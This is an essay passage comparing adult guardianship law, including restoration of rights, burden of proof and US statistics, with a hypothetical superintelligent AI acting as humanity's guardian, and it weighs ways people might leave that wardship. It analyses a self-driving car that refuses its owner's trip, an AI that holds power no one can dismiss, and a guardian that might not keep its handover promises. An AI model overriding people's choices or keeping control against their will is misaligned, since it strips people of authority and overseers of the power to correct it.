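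Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democracies could produce a gentler form of wardship. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described an "immense and tutelary power" that would look after citizens' pleasures and manage their main concerns. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, it would try to keep citizens in childhood forever. He thought elections would not cure this, because citizens would leave their dependence only long enough to choose a master and would then return to it.

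### How an adult gets her rights back

Suppose nobody had reviewed Ruth's case after her therapy, and she had to ask for her rights back. In Virginia, for example, Ruth, her guardian or anyone acting for her could petition the court. *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018) lists three grounds on which American courts end a guardianship. The ward may have regained the ability to decide, may now have enough support to manage without a guardian, or may never have met the legal criteria. Judges rely mostly on clinical reports and on how the ward comes across in court. Some also hear from friends and care workers, who may know more about whether the ward pays her bills.

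A ward who wants to end her guardianship usually has to prove her case, although someone else had to prove that she needed a guardian at the start. A 2017 study by the American Bar Association and Virginia Tech, cited in the National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship*, found that 34 jurisdictions set no standard of proof by statute. Eight states required the ward to produce clear and convincing evidence, and seven required her to show that her claim was more likely true than false. Only two followed the uniform act, which requires her to make an initial case and her opponents to then prove that she still needs a guardian.

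Even under the uniform act's approach, a ward can fail at the first step. North Dakota also shifts the burden to the guardian once the ward has made an initial showing. In Justia's *Guardianship & Conservatorship of M.E* (2017), a woman argued that no evidence showed she was unable to care for herself. The state's supreme court ruled against her because she had not made the initial showing, so the burden of proof never shifted to her guardian.

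Wards can find it harder to get to court than to win there. Nicholas Clouse was 18 when a car crash injured his brain and left him unable to recognise his family. KFF Health News' *A Catch-22 Trips Up Some in Legal Guardianship* reports that his mother and stepfather became his guardians and said the arrangement would be temporary. When he wanted to leave years later, he needed a lawyer, but his parents controlled his money. A disability-rights group represented him for free, and his parents eventually agreed to end the guardianship (Michigan Public, 2022). When Wood and Pogach wrote, only twelve states guaranteed a court-appointed lawyer to wards trying to end a guardianship.

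A guardian who opposes the petition can often charge the ward for the cost of doing so. A Colorado appeals court allowed this, and the legislature then stopped guardians from opposing a ward's own petition. In 17 states, judges can or must bar new petitions for up to a year. The National Council on Disability defends such limits as a way to avoid spending the ward's money on hopeless claims, but they also mean that someone who recovers during that period may have to wait months to petition again.

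Nobody knows how often American wards regain their rights. The 2017 study found 275 restorations in four states over three years. The typical ward was about 40, had a mental illness, lived at home and had been under guardianship for two to five years. Very few had dementia. Guardians had filed 40 per cent of the petitions, and most cases were uncontested. These figures cover only people who regained their rights, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. However, North Carolina supplied results for 223 petitions from 2010 to 2015, and about three quarters of them succeeded.

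Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, counted about 30 adults who regained their rights between October 2018 and March 2021. They were roughly 0.25 per cent of those under guardianship, or about one ward in a thousand each year. The Center for American Progress' *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans* gives a lower figure, ten restorations from 2015 to 2021, but the commission worked from the state's own court data. In 2025 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, still listed how long guardianships last and how they end as unanswered questions nationally.

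A low rate could mean that most wards still need a guardian. Dementia gets worse, and JLARC thought most wards would need a guardian for life. But if three quarters of petitions succeed in one state and almost nobody leaves guardianship in another, part of the explanation may be that few wards with a good case ever petition. JLARC found that many wards and families did not know they could petition or could not afford to.

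### Why doing well proves so little

A ward who does get to court may find it hard to prove that she no longer needs a guardian. In a 2004 Missouri case, a woman named Werner asked a court to end her guardianship and offered a new doctor's diagnosis of depression. According to *Ward Has Burden of Proving That Guardianship Should End*, the appeals court reasoned that even a correct diagnosis would not prove that she would "continue to do well without a guardian". She had been doing well while she had a guardian, so the court could attribute her good record to the guardianship.

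The reasoning is hard to rebut because it is partly right. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that Ruth could or could not manage alone. Suppose also that under a good guardian, 95 in 100 people who could manage alone have a good year, and so do 90 in 100 people who could not. If Ruth has a good year, the chance that she could manage alone rises from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent (95 ÷ 185). If she has a bad year, it falls to 33 per cent (5 ÷ 15). Her record under guardianship can therefore greatly weaken her case for ending it but barely strengthen it.

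The judge would learn much more by letting Ruth run her own affairs for three months while her brother stands by. If 85 in 100 capable people do well in such a trial, and only 20 in 100 incapable people do, success would raise the chance that she is capable to 81 per cent (85 ÷ 105). Kant's remark about learning to walk applies here, because a guardian who prevents every fall also prevents anyone from finding out whether the ward can walk, and may stop her from learning. Zoe Brennan-Krohn, a lawyer interviewed for the ACLU's *How Conservatorship Threatens Britney Spears’ Civil Rights*, warns that conservatorship limits people's chances to learn from their mistakes.

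A century of peace and good health under a superintelligence would be strong evidence that it was a good guardian, but very little evidence of whether people still needed one. Any disaster in that century would count against ending the guardianship. The most recent evidence of how humans behaved without a guardian would be a hundred years old, and would include the wars and accidents that had persuaded people to accept one.

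### Whether people would forget how to live without it

Mill worried that a passive people would never develop the ability to govern itself. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people under a superior AI would lose abilities they already have. He assumes that the AI is well aligned and acts in humanity's best interests. In his scenario, people hand over small decisions because the AI is better at making them, and then hand over larger ones. Institutions come to prefer the AI's judgement, and human skills waste away. Eventually the AI has, in effect, placed humanity under a conservatorship for humanity's own good.

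Krook's example is a self-driving car that must protect people from harm. On a rainy night, its owner wants to go to a best friend's birthday party, but the car refuses to drive because it judges the roads to be dangerous. If the car is right, the owner is safer at home but has been denied a choice that most adults would consider theirs to make.

The comparison with conservatorship only partly fits the car. A driver who always follows a navigation system has lost some practice but can still ignore it, whereas a conservatee has lost the legal power to choose. Handing over decisions becomes wardship only when the machine, or an institution that trusts it, can refuse to give them back. Krook's fourth assumption, that society will come to resist human decisions, covers this step, but he doesn't support it enough.

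He is also inconsistent about how permanent the damage would be. His abstract calls the decline "irrevocable", but he ends by saying people may take a long time to relearn their skills. The weaker claim better fits his evidence, much of which comes from surveys and self-reports. In a Microsoft study he cites, 319 office workers described how they used AI, and those with more confidence in it reported less critical thinking. They may have thought less about tasks that needed less thought, without losing any ability.

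Measurements of performance are more worrying. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using the tool to 22.4 per cent after about three months of routine use. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

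Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers but not the answers. These students did even better in practice, and on the exam they did about as well as the students who had practised without AI.

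Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in January 2026, in a study of 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Some participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored as well as people without it, though they chose that approach themselves and may simply have been more curious. The gain from AI is clearer in professional Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that players' moves improved after AI surpassed the best humans, as players studied its games and tried new ideas.

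These results suggest that losing skills is a real risk, but none of them shows that the loss would be "irrevocable". The Polish doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and nobody tested whether a few weeks of practice would restore their old detection rate. Permanent loss is more plausible across generations, once no living person has ever run a power grid or performed surgery unaided. Even then, a superintelligence could teach those skills better than any human teacher. In Bastani's experiment, the harm depended on whether the chatbot gave students the answers, and a superintelligent guardian would decide for everyone whether to do that.

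### Ways out for humanity

The simplest way to end wardship is to fix the date in advance. Nobody then has to certify that humans are ready, which avoids the problem of evidence. Goertzel's AI nanny has a deadline of 200 years, though it would then hand the world to another AI. The UN gave Italy ten years to administer Somaliland, and other countries were strong enough to hold Italy to that. A superintelligent guardian would have to hold itself to the deadline, perhaps while believing that millions of people would die if it left.

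A sudden departure could also be cruel. The Menominee lost their hospital when the United States ended its trust, and people who had relied on a guardian for two centuries could lose far more. It would be safer for the guardian to hand over control in stages, perhaps returning the courts after 10 years, the hospitals after 20 and the power grid after 30, with people working alongside it for five years before each transfer. If it did not return the courts in year 10, people would at least learn early not to rely on its other promises, although they could not force it to keep them.

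Periodic reauthorisation would let people decide whether they were ready to leave wardship. Virginia has moved part of the way towards this. Since July 2023, the Code of Virginia has required judges to schedule a review within a year of appointing a guardian and at least every three years after that, unless they find reviews unnecessary or impracticable. Its *Periodic review hearings* section requires them to consider whether the guardianship is still needed. California also reviews its conservatorships, but CalMatters (2021) noted that the kind Britney Spears was under did not expire each year. A guardianship subject only to review continues if nobody acts. Disability Rights California's *Spears Conservatorship just the Tip of the Iceberg* proposes that every conservatorship instead end after a set time unless someone proves it is still necessary.

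For humanity, the equivalent would be a guardian whose authority lapsed every 20 years unless people voted to renew it. This is better than a fixed end date because people could keep a guardian they still wanted. But voters would judge their own readiness largely from information the guardian supplied, and by the fourth vote hardly anyone would remember living without it. The citizens Tocqueville described would probably renew every time. The vote would mean more if people kept a few cities, hospitals and farms running without the guardian, so that they could vote no without losing essential services.

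People might also enhance their own minds until they no longer needed a guardian. Most adults can already manage ordinary life, so they would need no enhancement if that were the test for leaving. If they had to match the guardian instead, they might never succeed, because it can improve itself too. The guardian would probably also design the enhancements, and could make people more content to stay as well as cleverer. If only some people accepted enhancement, Wikler's argument suggests that they might become guardians of everyone else. Enhanced people could again understand much more of their world, but they might have to become quite different people to do so.

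The last option is for some communities to stay outside the guardian's care from the beginning. Nobody would have to certify their members as competent, and they would keep their skills by using them every day. They would also show how humans manage without a guardian, which can't be learned from a ward's own record. But their independence would still depend on the guardian's restraint. The people of North Sentinel Island, for example, reject contact, and they are safe from visitors partly because India, which is much stronger than they are, bars outsiders from approaching.

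A kind guardian would find this restraint difficult because it would see children in these communities die of diseases it could easily cure, and it might worry that someone there would build a dangerous weapon. It could offer medicine at the border, guarantee that anyone may leave, and inspect only for weapons that threaten people elsewhere. If it began to intervene whenever it could prevent a death, the communities would soon be back in its care.

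### Depending on care without being a ward

Some philosophers of disability would question the assumption behind all of these exits, that people should want to leave. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha does not speak and needs help with almost every daily task, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that dependence is a normal part of human life. Everyone begins life dependent, and many people end it that way. A society that treats independence as a condition of dignity insults people like Sesha, who will never be independent.

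Kittay also denies that unequal power is always domination. She says someone dominates another person by using power against that person's interests and without a legitimate purpose. A superintelligence that cared well for people would not dominate them in this sense, but it would in Pettit's, because they could not check its power. Kittay's definition describes a good carer's relationship with Sesha better than Pettit's does. But it gives people no way to tell a good carer from a bad one, and even Sesha's carers answer to her mother, the law and one another.

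Some people might choose lasting care for themselves. A tired parent could reasonably want someone wiser to run the household, and a monk who vows obedience may find himself freer to pray. These choices deserve respect, particularly if the person can reverse them. Mill would not enforce a contract to become a slave, because he thought freedom does not include the freedom to give it up for good. A choice made for humanity would also bind people not yet born. Kant held that one generation may not bind the next to fixed religious doctrines, since the next generation could not then correct the mistakes in them. The same objection applies to a guardian that nobody could ever dismiss.

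The disability movement has a better answer than permanent wardship or complete self-sufficiency. It wants people to make their own decisions while relying on others' help. Ed Roberts, a founder of the independent living movement in the United States, was paralysed by polio and needed help every day. He considered himself independent because he hired his assistants and told them what to do. American courts have begun to recognise this kind of independence. In 2018 a judge in Washington, D.C., replaced an older adult's guardianship with supported decision-making, the city's first such ruling for an older person. Marie Bergum, who has an intellectual disability, describes a similar release in *It Took Me 12 Years to Get Out of My Conservatorship* (2023). People who had lost skills under a superintelligence might likewise regain the right to make their own decisions long before they could manage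 without machines.

This weakens Krook's argument considerably, since lost skill makes wardship permanent only if people must recover every skill before they can leave. But Roberts could dismiss an assistant because he could hire another. If the guardian were the only source of medicine, electricity and advice, people who ended its authority would also lose the help they needed to live without it. To leave, they would need less powerful AI systems that the guardian did not run, and they would have to keep those systems working throughout the wardship.

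Wardship reliably ends only when someone other than the guardian decides it is over. A judge could discharge Ruth's brother as her guardian without his agreement. Under a superintelligent guardian, no one else would have that power by default, because any end date, vote or border would hold only while the guardian respected it. People could improve their chances of leaving by making the guardian's authority expire unless they renewed it, and by keeping enough of the world running without the guardian that they could safely let its authority expire.
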